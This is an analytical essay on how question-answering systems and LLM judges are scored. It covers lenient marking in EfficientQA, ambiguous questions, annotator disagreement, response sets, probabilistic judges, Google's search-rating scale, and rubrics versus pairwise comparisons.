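EfficientQA, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2020, labelled both questions and answers. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) describes how 18 teams built systems to answer real Google searches, most of them under storage limits. The systems are now outdated and their scores can't be used to judge current models, but the marking scheme is still worth studying because the organisers reported it in detail, including how often the raters disagreed.

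Each question had up to five reference answers, and a program first checked for an exact match with any of them. The organisers knew that this would reject some correct answers, so they also sent the answers of the eight top systems to human raters. Three people rated each answer separately, in three steps:

1. They worked out what the question meant and what the asker wanted, searching the web if necessary.
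2. They decided whether the question was ambiguous, meaning that it could lead to different answers depending on when or where someone asked it, what the asker had in mind, or the opinion of the person answering.
3. They rated the answer "definitely correct" if it was right on a usual reading of the question, "possibly correct" if it could be right on some reading, and "definitely incorrect" otherwise.

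"Ambiguous" here covers questions that depend on time or opinion, as well as those like "What is the capital of Georgia?" For questions whose answers change, such as who won the last season of a baking show, the organisers told raters to imagine that someone could have asked at any time since the web began, and to choose "possibly correct" if the answer might have been right at some point.

An answer counted as definitely correct if at least two of the three raters said so. It counted as possibly correct if at least two chose "definitely" or "possibly", so the "possibly correct" figures below include the definitely correct answers.

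| System | Exact match | Definitely correct | Possibly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft UnitedQA | 54.00% | 65.80% | 78.12% |
| Facebook Hybrid | 53.89% | 67.38% | 79.88% |
| Facebook, under 6 GiB | 53.33% | 65.18% | 76.09% |
| UCL and Facebook, under 500 MiB | 33.44% | 39.40% | 47.37% |
| NAVER RDR, under 500 MiB | 32.06% | 42.23% | 54.95% |

Microsoft's system gained nearly 12 points when people marked its answers, and another 12 when "possibly correct" was enough. Such gains matter to someone choosing a system because they varied enough to change the ranking. Facebook Hybrid overtook Microsoft, and NAVER, which gained 10 points on the "definitely correct" measure, overtook the UCL and Facebook system, which gained 6. Exact match had apparently been unfair to NAVER's system in particular.

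Most of the first gain probably came from better matching of answers to the key, rather than from accepting different valid answers. The organisers examined 50 questions for which raters had judged an answer definitely correct although it did not match the key. In 60% of them, the answer meant the same as the key, as with "around 930 BCE" and "about 930 BCE". Any competent judge could accept these without a label saying that the question has several valid answers. In another 14%, the answer and the key differed in their level of detail. An ambiguous reference to a person or event explained 20%. Only 6% were open questions, such as one that asked for a city in the Midwest, for which the key had Des Moines and a system answered Kansas City.

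The second gain is more relevant, but some of it is dubious. The organisers looked at 50 questions with answers that raters had found possibly correct. In 20%, it was unclear what sort of answer the asker wanted. For example, someone who asks when the cartoon character Naruto learned of a death could want the episode's title or its broadcast date. In 18%, the answer depended on the date of the question. But the organisers put up to another 18% in categories they considered closer to invalid. One system named Fort Hood as the largest US military base by population, which was false, although Wikipedia said so at the time. The figure of 78.12% for Microsoft therefore probably includes some answers that should have been marked wrong. The organisers used "definitely correct" as their main measure, which seems sensible.

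#### Agreement between the raters

The raters agreed much more about whether answers were correct than about whether questions were ambiguous. Two raters agreed on whether an answer was definitely correct 85.7% of the time (kappa 0.714), and on whether it was at least possibly correct 76.7% of the time (kappa 0.534). They agreed on whether the question was ambiguous only 61.3% of the time (kappa 0.226), which implies that they would have agreed on half of the questions by chance.

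This favours labelling answers, but not conclusively. Many answers will have been obviously right or wrong, while the instructions combined several quite different kinds of ambiguity in one yes-or-no decision. Still, if a test had relied on one rater to decide which questions deserve lenient scoring, its results would have depended heavily on who that rater was.

Raters can agree that a question is ambiguous and still disagree about which answers to accept. All three raters found "who has the most superbowl rings" ambiguous, since it could be about a player, a team or anyone, including coaches. They split across all three labels on "Pittsburgh Steelers", which is the right answer if the question is about teams. Two of the three rated "Tom Brady" definitely correct and nobody rated him incorrect, although two coaches had more rings. The raters were evidently making different guesses about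 what a typical asker wants to know.

#### Rankings on the unambiguous questions

The organisers then asked whether ambiguity had distorted the ranking. They looked only at questions that none of the three raters had called ambiguous and for which at least three of the five original annotators had given a short answer. They report that 51.5% of the questions met both conditions, which is hard to reconcile with the raters' average agreement of 61.3%. With three raters, either all three pairs agree on a question or only one pair does, so that average means the raters were unanimous on about 42% of the questions. The share that no rater called ambiguous can't be higher than that. Perhaps the two figures cover different sets of questions.

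Microsoft's system drops from second to third and Facebook's 6 GiB system rises from third to second when only the unambiguous questions are counted, although Min and colleagues write that the overall rankings are unchanged. Microsoft's system scores 65.80% definitely correct on all questions and 78.24% on the unambiguous ones, compared with 65.18% and 79.12% for Facebook's. The two also swap places on the "possibly correct" measure. The other six systems keep their positions on the "definitely correct" measure.

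The ranking hardly changed. The percentages for the unambiguous questions are all consistent with a total of 340 questions, which would mean that Facebook's system got three more right than Microsoft's. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The stable ranking supports the organisers' view that raters can disagree about individual questions without much effect on the order of the systems. It also weakens the case for accepting "possibly correct" answers if the only aim is to rank the systems.

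The organisers did not use their broader definition of correctness when the best systems played against teams of human trivia experts. They left out questions that were too ambiguous and had a person research each answer, who could still accept answers outside the key. For "what does it mean to cross over the rainbow bridge", "to pass away" counted although the key had only "heaven". Some ambiguous questions remained. Asked who said "I'll make mincemeat out of you", the human team reasonably looked for the person who first said it, while the key had the cartoon cat Klondike Kat. Even when questions are carefully chosen, markers may therefore still need to accept answers outside the key.

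### Answers that name several candidates

A cautious system might answer the question about Super Bowl rings with both Tom Brady and the Pittsburgh Steelers. Accepting any valid answer doesn't by itself settle how to mark such a reply, and existing tests have contradictory rules for it.

*Why Don't You Know?* shows that how an answer should be marked depends on the type of question. The paper used GPT-5, with human checks, to write 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single answer, one that accepts any of several answers, and one that lacks the information needed to answer it. For single-answer questions, the judge is instructed to reject a reply of the form "X or Y" unless every candidate is correct. This is a sensible rule against hedging, since a system that says "1945 or 1946" has not shown that it knows the year.

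If a question asks for one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, "Royalists" is correct, and so is "Royalists and Parliamentarians". One wrong item fails the whole reply, so naming fewer items is safer. A system with an independent 90% chance of being right about each item passes 90% of the time when it names one item and 73% of the time when it names three.

For questions with missing information, such as "When was that building constructed?", the judge only passes a system that asks for clarification, points out the problem or declines to answer. A system that asks for clarification but also gives a concrete answer fails. When not told to ask for clarification, the five tested models almost never did. Llama 3.1 8B asked for it on 3.5% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on none. Newer models may behave differently. The rule against concrete answers makes sense when the building could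 be any in the world, but less so for the question about Georgia. A reply that gives Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the US state would probably fail, even though the asker would have nothing left to clarify.

The judge prompt in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* tells the judge to accept any answer on a stored list as a full answer, but to reject a reply that gives several possible answers for the same target without choosing one. Taken literally, the second instruction can fail a reply containing two answers that would each pass alone. This is reasonable when the list contains only different names for the same thing, because a system would rarely need to hedge between them, but when the list contains different valid answers, it would penalise a system for mentioning more of them.

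*ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) takes the opposite approach by requiring a system to give every valid short answer and explain why there is more than one. For example, a system asked who ruled France in 1830 should name both Charles X and his successor and mention the revolution that replaced one with the other. The test contains 6,316 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, each with at least one paragraph-long answer written by a trained annotator.

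This rule suits people who don't know that their question is ambiguous, but it is hard to satisfy. One of the test's measures is the share of the stored short answers that appear in the reply. Annotators who had the list of readings included 98.4% of the answers, while people who had only the question and had to find the readings themselves included 51.8%. The people without the list may have judged some readings too unlikely to mention, or found valid ones that were not on it, so their lower score doesn't show that they did bad work.

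A score for coverage also rewards length. One older system returned a Wikipedia passage for each question. These passages averaged 197 words and contained 45.0% of the stored answers. The best system that wrote its own replies averaged 72 words and contained 41.0%. In a blind comparison on 45 questions, judges liked the two about equally. Stelmakh and colleagues therefore use an overall score that combines two measures. The first is a different measure of coverage, based on whether another model can extract the right short answers from the reply. The second is how closely the wording resembles an annotator's answer, which penalises padding. They also left out 417 questions with more than six readings because so many would not fit into a coherent paragraph.

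None of these rules would work for every question, so a label on the question is useful even to someone who checks every answer. With the label, a marker can tell whether "A or B" is an attempt to hide ignorance or a reasonable reply. For the student with $600, two affordable laptops and a sentence on how they differ may well be better advice than one laptop, but a list of fifteen would be worse, even though it is more likely to include model A.

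## The case for recording how judgments are spread

Lenient scoring still gives each answer a single mark, which is awkward when careful people disagree about an answer. Suppose ten careful people judge whether the $300 laptop with a two-hour battery is good advice for the student with $600. Six accept it because it leaves money for other things, and four reject it because a day of lectures is longer than two hours. If the marker goes with the majority, the answer gets the same mark as model B, which all ten might accept. Some researchers would record the six-to-four split instead, because they consider such disagreement a result in itself, which a single label would lose.

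EfficientQA recorded the three-way split over "Pittsburgh Steelers" as "possibly correct". It would have recorded the same label if all three raters had chosen "possibly correct", so the label doesn't distinguish a dispute from a consensus.

### Plank's argument against the single label

Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, uses "human label variation" to mean plausible differences between the labels that people give the same item. She avoids "disagreement" because it suggests that the differing views cannot all be valid. Annotators may differ because the item is ambiguous, they are unsure, their opinions differ, or several labels are correct. She counts differences caused by inattention as errors instead.

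Plank accepts a single label for questions such as what the capital of Italy is or whether a picture contains a bird, but she objects to researchers treating other questions the same way. In one of her examples, someone asks "Everything ok?" and gets the reply "I'm just mad at my agent". Annotators labeling the reply as yes or no may reasonably differ, and a majority vote would hide their disagreement.

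The usual remedies are to combine the labels into one or to drop the items on which people disagree. Combining them leaves room for only one view. Dropping items (exclusion) wastes data, and Plank cites a study in which models trained only on high-agreement items could do worse. The amount of data lost may be large, since Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, whom Plank also cites, found plausible variation in at least 20% of their items, which asked what people infer from a text.

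Plank's objection to accuracy is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose 60% of people would accept the $300 laptop. One judge predicts that 60% will accept it, and another predicts 99%. Both expect a majority to accept it, so a test that stores only the majority label marks both as correct. Cross-entropy, one of the alternatives Plank lists, separates them. If p is the real share and q the predicted one, it is

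−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)],

and lower is better. The first judge gets 0.67 and the second 1.85. Plank observes that even most papers proposing ways to learn from human variation still test their methods against single labels.

Her paper makes an argument and surveys other work, so it does not measure how much evaluators lose by storing only one label. But her first practical request is a modest one, that researchers publish each annotator's labels for at least a small part of the data. The organisers of EfficientQA had already paid for three ratings of each answer, so publishing all three would have cost them almost nothing.

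### Guidelines that decide and guidelines that ask

The meaning of a six-to-four split among annotators depends on their instructions. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) distinguish prescriptive guidelines, which ask annotators to apply one standard whatever they think of it, from descriptive guidelines, which invite each annotator's own view.

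A prescriptive guideline for the laptop question might be to accept any real laptop that costs at most $600 and runs for at least six hours on its battery. The $300 laptop then fails, and nearly all ten people should say so. If four of them accept it, they have misread either the guideline or the specifications. Under a descriptive guideline, annotators might instead answer the question, "Would you be happy with this advice if you were the student?" A split in their answers is then information about students, and there is no reason to train the annotators until they agree.

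Röttger and colleagues want the people who build a dataset to choose one kind and say which, though they do not think that one is always better. This seems right, because when an instruction is as vague as "accept the answer if it is reasonable", some annotators apply their own standard and others guess at the researcher's. Nobody can then tell whether a split comes from a difference of opinion or a badly written guideline.

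The argument for recording the spread of judgments is strongest when the guidelines are descriptive. For example, an evaluator who wants to know how students would receive a chatbot's advice needs the students' separate views, whereas checking whether the chatbot follows a shop's advice policy requires one standard.

### Ten answers to every question about a picture

A well-known test from 2015 built the spread of answers into its score. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, collected questions about pictures, such as "What color are her eyes?", and had ten people answer each one. They did this because several answers may be correct, as with "white", "tan" and "off-white", and because people sometimes disagree outright. If n of the ten people gave exactly the same answer as the system, the system's score for that question is

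min(n / 3, 1).

An answer earns full marks if three or more people gave it, 0.67 if two did, and 0.33 if one did. Before comparing answers, a program removes punctuation and articles, converts number words to digits and ignores capitalization.

Suppose ten people are asked the colour of a wall, and five write "white", three "tan" and two "off-white". The last column shows a simpler alternative, which scores each answer by the share of the ten people who gave it.

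| System's answer | People who gave it | Score on the test | Share of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tan | 3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Off-white | 2 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| Beige | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test's rule works well here because it gives full marks to both "white" and "tan", while the simpler rule would penalise a system for choosing the less popular of two good answers. It also limits the damage from one careless annotator, whose answer is worth only a third of a mark. It unfairly marks down "beige", but so would any method that matches strings.

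The rule works badly when the answers conflict. Kafle and Kanan (2016), in *Visual Question Answering*, found that both "yes" and "no" had enough support to earn full marks on more than 13% of the yes/no questions. If eight people say "yes" and two say "no", a system that answers "no" still gets 0.67. An answer earns full marks once three people have given it, however many gave the other answer. A system that answered "yes" to every yes/no question would have scored 71% on them, although "yes" was the majority answer to only 58%.

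Not all of the 13% are mistakes. Kafle and Kanan show the question "Would you like to fly in that?", to which four people said yes and six said no. This is a matter of taste, so full marks for either answer seem fair. If the same split occurred on "Is it raining?", one group would presumably be wrong. The ten answers alone don't distinguish these cases, so someone still has to decide whether the question is subjective. The spread therefore supplements a multiple-valid-answers label but can't replace it.

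Other examples show what can go wrong when answers are longer. Ten people answered "Where is the dog?" for a picture of a dog eating from its bowl. Their answers included "on floor", "near food bowl", "inside" and "feeding station", and no answer appeared more than twice. The highest possible score was therefore 0.67, although nobody disagreed about where the dog was. Five people wrote "yes" when asked why they would say that a woman doing a handstand was strong. This received full marks despite not answering the question, while "headstand" and "handstand" received a third each. For 59% of the "why" questions, fewer than three people gave exactly the same answer.

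These examples mix differences in wording with differences in opinion. A current language model could group "on floor" with "floor" and spot that "yes" is not a reason, so some of the trouble came from the tools available in 2015. The laptop question would still be difficult. Ten people might recommend ten different laptops, and their answers wouldn't show whether they disagree about any of them. We would learn more by showing ten people the same recommendation and asking each whether it is acceptable. The remaining work in this section records judgments of that sort.

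### Forced choices and response sets

The way annotators give their judgments can also hide part of the spread. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how evaluators choose which LLM judge to trust. Usually, several people rate each item, a majority vote turns their ratings into one label, and the evaluator picks the judge that agrees with those labels most often.

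Most such ratings are forced choices, in which each person must pick one option. An annotator asked whether the $300 laptop is an acceptable answer must say "yes" or "no", even if both seem defensible. The alternative is a response set, in which the annotator picks every reasonable option. With two options, there are three possible response sets: only "yes", only "no", or both.

Guerdan and colleagues connect the two formats with a matrix. Each column stands for a response set, and each entry is the probability that someone with that set picks a given option when forced. Suppose that people who find both options reasonable say "yes" a quarter of the time:

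| Forced choice | Only "yes" | Only "no" | Both reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "No" | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

If 30% of people have the first set, 30% the second and 40% the third, the share who say "yes" when forced to choose is 1 × 0.30 + 0 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.40. This example leaves out the full model's second matrix, which accounts for lapses of attention.

We can compare these people with two hypothetical judges, since a judge can also give a spread of answers if the evaluator asks it the same question many times.

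| | Only "yes" | Only "no" | Both reasonable | Says "yes" when forced | Finds "yes" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| Judge 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Judge 2 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |

Judge 1 has exactly the same response sets as the people. But when it finds both options reasonable, it says "yes" 90% of the time, so its majority label is "yes" and the people's is "no". Judge 2 never finds both options reasonable, but its forced choices match the people's perfectly, so an evaluator who looks only at forced choices will pick judge 2. If the judge must then pass every answer that at least half of people would find reasonable, judge 2 will reject this answer, although 70% of people find it reasonable.

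Adding more annotators would not solve the problem. With two options, the forced choices give only one number, the share who say "yes", but it takes two numbers to describe how common each of the three response sets is. Many different mixes of response sets therefore produce the same 40%.

A response set loses some information by not recording how people break ties. If those who find both options reasonable say "no" three times out of four, perhaps they think the laptop is slightly worse than acceptable. But a forced "no" could mean a firm rejection, a slight preference, or a habit of saying no when in doubt, so an evaluator who wants to know which way people lean should ask them directly.

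#### What the usual method costs

The first version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) tested five models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The judge chosen by the usual method did 34% worse than the one chosen by taking response sets into account. The final version covers nine commercial models and 11 rating tasks. In that version, judges chosen by the usual method were up to 31% worse, though a typical loss would be smaller.

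"Worse" here means worse at a job the evaluator wants done, such as making the same decisions as people about which outputs to block, or estimating how many of a system's outputs have some property. In a draft of the final version, Guerdan and colleagues describe a task on whether summaries are fluent. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one measure of agreement based on forced choices, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. In another task, on whether one sentence follows from another, the same judge came first on both Cohen's kappa and the direct test. The notes published with the code for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* give an example in which the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, came fourth by the usual method.

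These are old models, and newer ones may break ties differently. The larger reservation is that the annotators' response sets were unknown because, according to the draft, the existing datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues constructed the sets from an assumption about one number, β, the probability that someone who chose the negative option would also have found the positive one reasonable. In the table above, 60% of people say "no" when forced to choose, and half of those find both options reasonable, so β is 0.5. For judge 1, β is about 0.12.

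The researchers measured β for the judges by asking each of them in both formats, ten times per item. It varied widely between judges, from 0.1 to 0.53 on the fluency task. For the people, they assumed various values within the judges' range. When β was below about 0.2 or 0.3, the best measure based on forced choices did nearly as well as response sets. Above that, the gap grew. The study makes a good case that judges break ties in different ways and shows how much this could matter, but the actual effect depends on how people break ties, which the researchers didn't measure.

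It also assumed that everyone breaks ties in the same way. That is doubtful for the laptop question, since a student who is short of money may lean towards "yes", while one who spends long days on campus may lean towards "no".

Even so, the practical advice is sensible. The simplest fix is to add a "maybe" option and tell annotators to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Each of the three possible response sets then has its own option, so no information is lost. If that isn't possible, evaluators can ask for response sets. If they already have a large collection of forced choices, they can collect both forced choices and response sets on about 100 items and use those to estimate the matrix. In the draft's experiments, this worked almost as well as knowing the matrix exactly.

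The advice for people who have only forced choices is less settled. They should compare the full shares of "yes" and "no" instead of the majority labels. The draft recommends measuring the difference between the two distributions with Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the notes with the code recommend Jensen–Shannon divergence.

### Judges that predict the spread

Asking ten people about every answer would be slow, so some researchers train models to predict how people would divide. *ORCA*, one such project, collected 11,721 annotations of 3,580 question-answer pairs and models the judgments with Beta distributions. A Beta distribution is a curve over scores from 0 to 1, and two positive numbers, a and b, set its shape. Its mean is a / (a + b). Curves with the same mean can have very different shapes, so a curve can show how judgments are spread as well as their average.

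If a and b are both 20, most scores are close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. This would describe an answer that nearly everyone considers half right, such as one that names two of four filming locations. If a and b are both 0.5, the mean is still 0.5, but the scores cluster near 0 and 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.35. This would describe an answer that some people accept and others reject, like the $300 laptop. The average score alone would not distinguish the two answers.

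The curve has only two parameters, so it can't represent some patterns of opinion, such as one group near 0, another near 0.5 and a third near 1. The data also include few judgments of each answer, with 11,721 annotations of 3,580 pairs, or about 3.3 per pair on average. If 60% of people would accept an answer, three annotators will still be unanimous 28% of the time. A model trained on thousands of answers may learn which kinds tend to divide people, but three judgments are weak evidence of how divisive any one answer is.

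Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to predict a simpler quantity. Given a request and two responses, A and B, the judge states the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer B. B wins whether 80% or 51% of people prefer it, but the judge should report a different probability in each case.

It may seem that training such a judge requires many labels for each pair, but one label is enough if the reward is right. Let p be the judge's prediction, and let y be 1 if the one available label prefers B and 0 if it prefers A. The judge's reward is

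1 − (p − y)².

Suppose 70% of people prefer B. If the judge always predicts 1, it scores 1 on 70% of such pairs and 0 on the rest, an average of 0.70. If it predicts 0.5, it scores 0.75 every time. If it predicts 0.7, it scores 0.91 when the label is B and 0.51 when it is A, an average of 0.79. No other prediction has a higher average, so the score rewards the judge for reporting the true share, even though each label is a single vote.

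Li and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training on averaged labels, with 50,000 labels for each. This method used 50,000 pairs with one label each, and ordinary training used 5,000 pairs with ten labels each. The table gives the mean squared error (lower is better) of the predicted shares for two small models from 2024.

| Method | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| The untrained model states a probability | 0.126 | 0.182 |
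| Probability computed from the model's raw output | 0.116 | 0.178 |
| The same, after one overall correction for overconfidence | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Trained on ten labels for each of 5,000 pairs (better of two versions) | 0.097 | 0.103 |
| Trained on one label for each of 50,000 pairs | 0.076 | 0.089 |

The judges with one label per pair did best. Li and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of requests, but the two groups were also trained with different methods, so variety may not fully explain the result. For Gemma, a single correction that made all its predictions less extreme achieved most of the improvement without this training, reducing the error from 0.116 to 0.084.

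The errors are still large. An error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical miss of about 28 percentage points, which is enough to confuse an even split with a clear majority. Each target share comes from ten votes, and the resulting noise can account for at most a third of the 0.076.

A more basic problem is that the votes came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, not from people. The trained judges therefore learned from one model's simulation of how people differ. The researchers did run a check on 1,000 comparisons, each labelled by three human experts, and the trained Gemma matched the experts' majority vote 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. This shows that the judge is reasonably good at picking the popular response, but that is the kind of single label the project set out to replace. The check did not test whether the judge can predict a 60–40 split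 among real people.

### The cost of asking more people

The obvious objection to recording how judgments are spread is the expense. If lenient scoring of 20 systems on 1,000 questions takes thousands of judgments, asking ten people each time takes tens of thousands. The picture test had ten answers for each of its 614,163 questions about photographs, or more than six million in all. Kafle and Kanan list the expense among the drawbacks of its method.

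Small panels are cheaper, but they give poor estimates of how judgments are spread. When 60% of people hold a given judgment, the standard error of a panel's estimate is about 28 percentage points with three annotators, 15 with ten and 5 with a hundred. A panel of ten can show that an answer is controversial, but it can't reliably distinguish 60% from 75%.

An evaluator does not need to know precisely what share of people accept each answer, though. To estimate the average share across a system's answers, it is usually better to ask one person about each of 1,000 answers than ten people about each of 100, for the same reason that a pollster would rather interview 1,000 people once than 100 people ten times. But single judgments cannot show which answers divide people. A reasonable compromise is to collect one judgment for most answers and ten for a random sample, and to report the spread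 for the sample. This is close to what Plank asks for.

Response sets may take longer to collect, since annotators have to consider every option. According to the notes with the code for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, they could save time when there are only two or three options, because annotators no longer agonise over which to choose, but could take longer when there are many. The notes include no measurements of either effect.

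### When a split is only noise

A second objection is that some of the spread is carelessness. Suppose all careful people would accept an answer, but each annotator presses the wrong button 10% of the time. The chance that ten annotators all accept it is then 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%. On the other 65% of such answers, at least one annotator will seem to disagree, and on about 7%, three or more will. A researcher who treats every nine-to-one split as a minority opinion will therefore often mistake errors for disagreement.

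This is a good reason not to treat every lone dissent as meaningful, and it favours rules like the picture test's, which gives full marks only to answers that at least three people gave. It is a weaker reason for going back to majority labels, because a majority vote removes real minority views along with most random slips. Separating error from real variation takes other evidence, such as annotators' reasons or a second round of labels from the same people.

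Noise is a greater worry when the spread comes from a model judge. If a judge accepts the $300 laptop in six runs out of ten, its output may simply be unstable, and the result does not show that 60% of people would accept the laptop. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) documents this inconsistency across several text-generation tasks. Li and colleagues found that their untrained Qwen model gave consistent verdicts on only 50% of pairs when they swapped the order of the two responses, a change that does not reflect any difference in human opinion. Training raised the figure to 90%, so some of this noise can be removed, but the spread that remains is not evidence about people unless someone checks it against their judgments.

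Agreement can also mislead, as it did when no rater in EfficientQA rejected "Tom Brady". Ten people might all accept model D because none of them checked the claim about its memory. Evaluators therefore need to settle the facts first and ask for opinions only on questions the facts don't settle.

### Getting back to one number

People who compare chatbots want a score, and a thousand distributions are not a score. But it is easy to turn them into one. The evaluator can average the shares of people who accept each answer, or choose a threshold and count the answers that reach it. The difficulty is that these methods can rank systems differently. Suppose two systems answer the same five questions, and these are the shares of people who accept each answer:

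| | Shares accepting the five answers | Average | Accepted by at least half | Accepted by at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 100%, 100%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 76% | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| System Y | 90%, 90%, 90%, 40%, 40% | 70% | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

X wins on the average and at the lower threshold, and Y wins at the higher one. Critics could say that this makes the results arbitrary, and that a company could pick whichever threshold makes its product look best. The second point is a real risk, but evaluators can reduce it by choosing the threshold before they see any answers.

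The first point applies equally to single labels. A majority vote uses a threshold of one half, and readers can't try another if only the result is stored. One half may be too low for advice about medicines, where a recommendation that 40% of doctors reject should worry us. It may be too high for film recommendations, since a film that a third of people would love can be an excellent suggestion. Guerdan and colleagues call the choice of threshold a policy decision. An evaluator can choose a threshold, publish one headline figure, and release the separate judgments so that readers can apply a different threshold.

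## The case for grading usefulness instead of correctness

The share of people who accept an answer doesn't measure how good it is. Everyone might accept both model A and a $450 laptop with a dim screen, although one is a much better buy. Some evaluators therefore ask how well an answer serves the person who asked. They grade each answer on a scale, score it against a list of criteria, or judge which of two answers is more helpful.

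Grading usefulness still requires checking facts, since recommending a laptop that doesn't exist helps no one. But useful advice takes more than accuracy, so two accurate answers can get different marks. The evaluator also has to decide whose needs count, which is usually unnecessary when marking against an answer key.

### How Google's raters grade search results

Search engines had this problem long before chatbots did. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* that about 16,000 contractors rate Google's search results. Their manual, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), is 182 pages long, and the September 2025 edition was still current in October 2026.

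A rater first works out what the query could mean and what the searcher is trying to do. Some meanings are common, some are unlikely, and some have no chance of being right, such as an overheated dog for the query "hot dog". The rater then grades each result on the Needs Met scale.

| Grade | When a rater gives it |
|---|---|
| Fully Meets | The searcher clearly wants one specific result, and this is it |
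| Highly Meets | The result is very helpful for a reasonable reading of the query |
| Moderately Meets | The result is helpful for a reasonable reading |
| Slightly Meets | The result is less helpful for a reasonable reading, or helpful for an unlikely one |
| Fails to Meet | The result is no use to all or almost all searchers |

Google allows the top grade only if the need is specific and unambiguous, almost everyone who types the query wants the same page or fact, and the result would completely satisfy almost all of them. Most queries don't meet these conditions. The manual's examples include "knitting", because some people want patterns and others want videos, and "ada", which could mean the American Dental Association, the American Diabetes Association or the Americans with Disabilities Act.

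One of the manual's examples is close to the laptop question. Someone in Washington, D.C. searches for "nearby coffee shops" and gets a list of popular ones within a few miles. Google considers this result very helpful and grades it Highly Meets. It doesn't give the top grade because the area has so many coffee shops that this list is unlikely to satisfy everyone.

"Best laptop for a student" would presumably have the same upper limit, Highly Meets. Any number of results can get that rating, so pages recommending different laptops can both receive it. The limit partly serves as a label for questions with multiple valid answers, but the rater still has to assess each result.

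The scale also separates answers that are equally correct. For the query "what country is mount fuji in", a box that prominently displays the answer gets Fully Meets. A web page that gives the same answer among a lot of other information about the mountain gets Highly Meets, because the searcher has to do more work to find it.

Some of this advice does not transfer well to chatbots. Google tells raters to give high grades to product pages that let people browse and compare, so a guide to ten laptops might score higher than a page about one. That makes sense for someone using a search engine, but a person who asks a chatbot for a recommendation may want the chatbot to do the comparing.

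Raters also have to set aside their own preferences and represent the people in their area. This makes the task prescriptive in Röttger and colleagues' sense, but the standard is other people's needs, which raters have to guess. The EfficientQA raters disagreed when they had to make similar guesses about Super Bowl rings.

A usefulness score is also harder to interpret than accuracy. Google combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 100 called information satisfaction. Rijo reports that Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, explained the unit to a court in 2023 by estimating that losing Wikipedia would lower the score by about half a point.

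### Rubrics and comparisons

A rubric divides usefulness into criteria, gives points for each, and sometimes deducts points for faults. The table applies an invented rubric to three answers to the student with $600. The $300 laptop is the one with the two-hour battery, and model D is the one described as having twice its real memory.

| Criterion | Points | Model B | $300 laptop | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
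| Names a laptop that shops sell | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Costs at most $600 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Battery lasts at least six hours | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Explains why it suits a student | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions a drawback | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives a false specification | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Total | | 7 | 6 | 4 |

The rubric shows where each answer lost points, so a reader who disagrees with the result can see why. For example, a reader might object that the $300 laptop scores only one point less than model B. If the battery were worth four points, the gap would be three. The person who writes the rubric decides how much the battery counts for every student, including those who always work near a socket and have less need for a long battery life.

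In a pairwise comparison, an annotator sees two answers and picks the better one, without having to say how much a battery is worth. Google uses this method too, and Rijo reports that it ran 124,942 side-by-side experiments in 2023. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, describe its best-known use for language models, the website Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a request, reads responses from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or for a tie. The site then gives each model a score, chosen so that the chance of model i beating model j is

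e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ)),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the two scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model. Equal scores imply an even contest, and a lead of 0.2 implies winning about 55% of the time.

The tie option matters for recommendations because two models may serve a student equally well. Suppose model X gives clearly better advice on 30 of 100 requests, model Y is better on 20, and the other 50 are even. If each tie counts as half a win, X wins 55 to 45. Without a tie option, annotators have to pick a winner on the 50 even requests. If they pick the longer response each time, and Y's is longer on 35 of them, Y wins 55 to 45.

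A comparison can't show whether the winner is any good. If both systems recommend $1,500 laptops that are over budget, one system may still win. Under the rubric above, both would lose two points.

### A test with lawyers

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *JudgmentBench*. They took 30 tasks typical of work at large law firms, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write responses at three levels. They instructed it to produce "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities, including precision and nuance. For each task, a lawyer either scored one response from each level against a rubric written by legal experts or compared the three responses in pairs. The 51 lawyers made 1,539 rubric assessments and 1,530 comparisons.

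| | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs in which the higher level won | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
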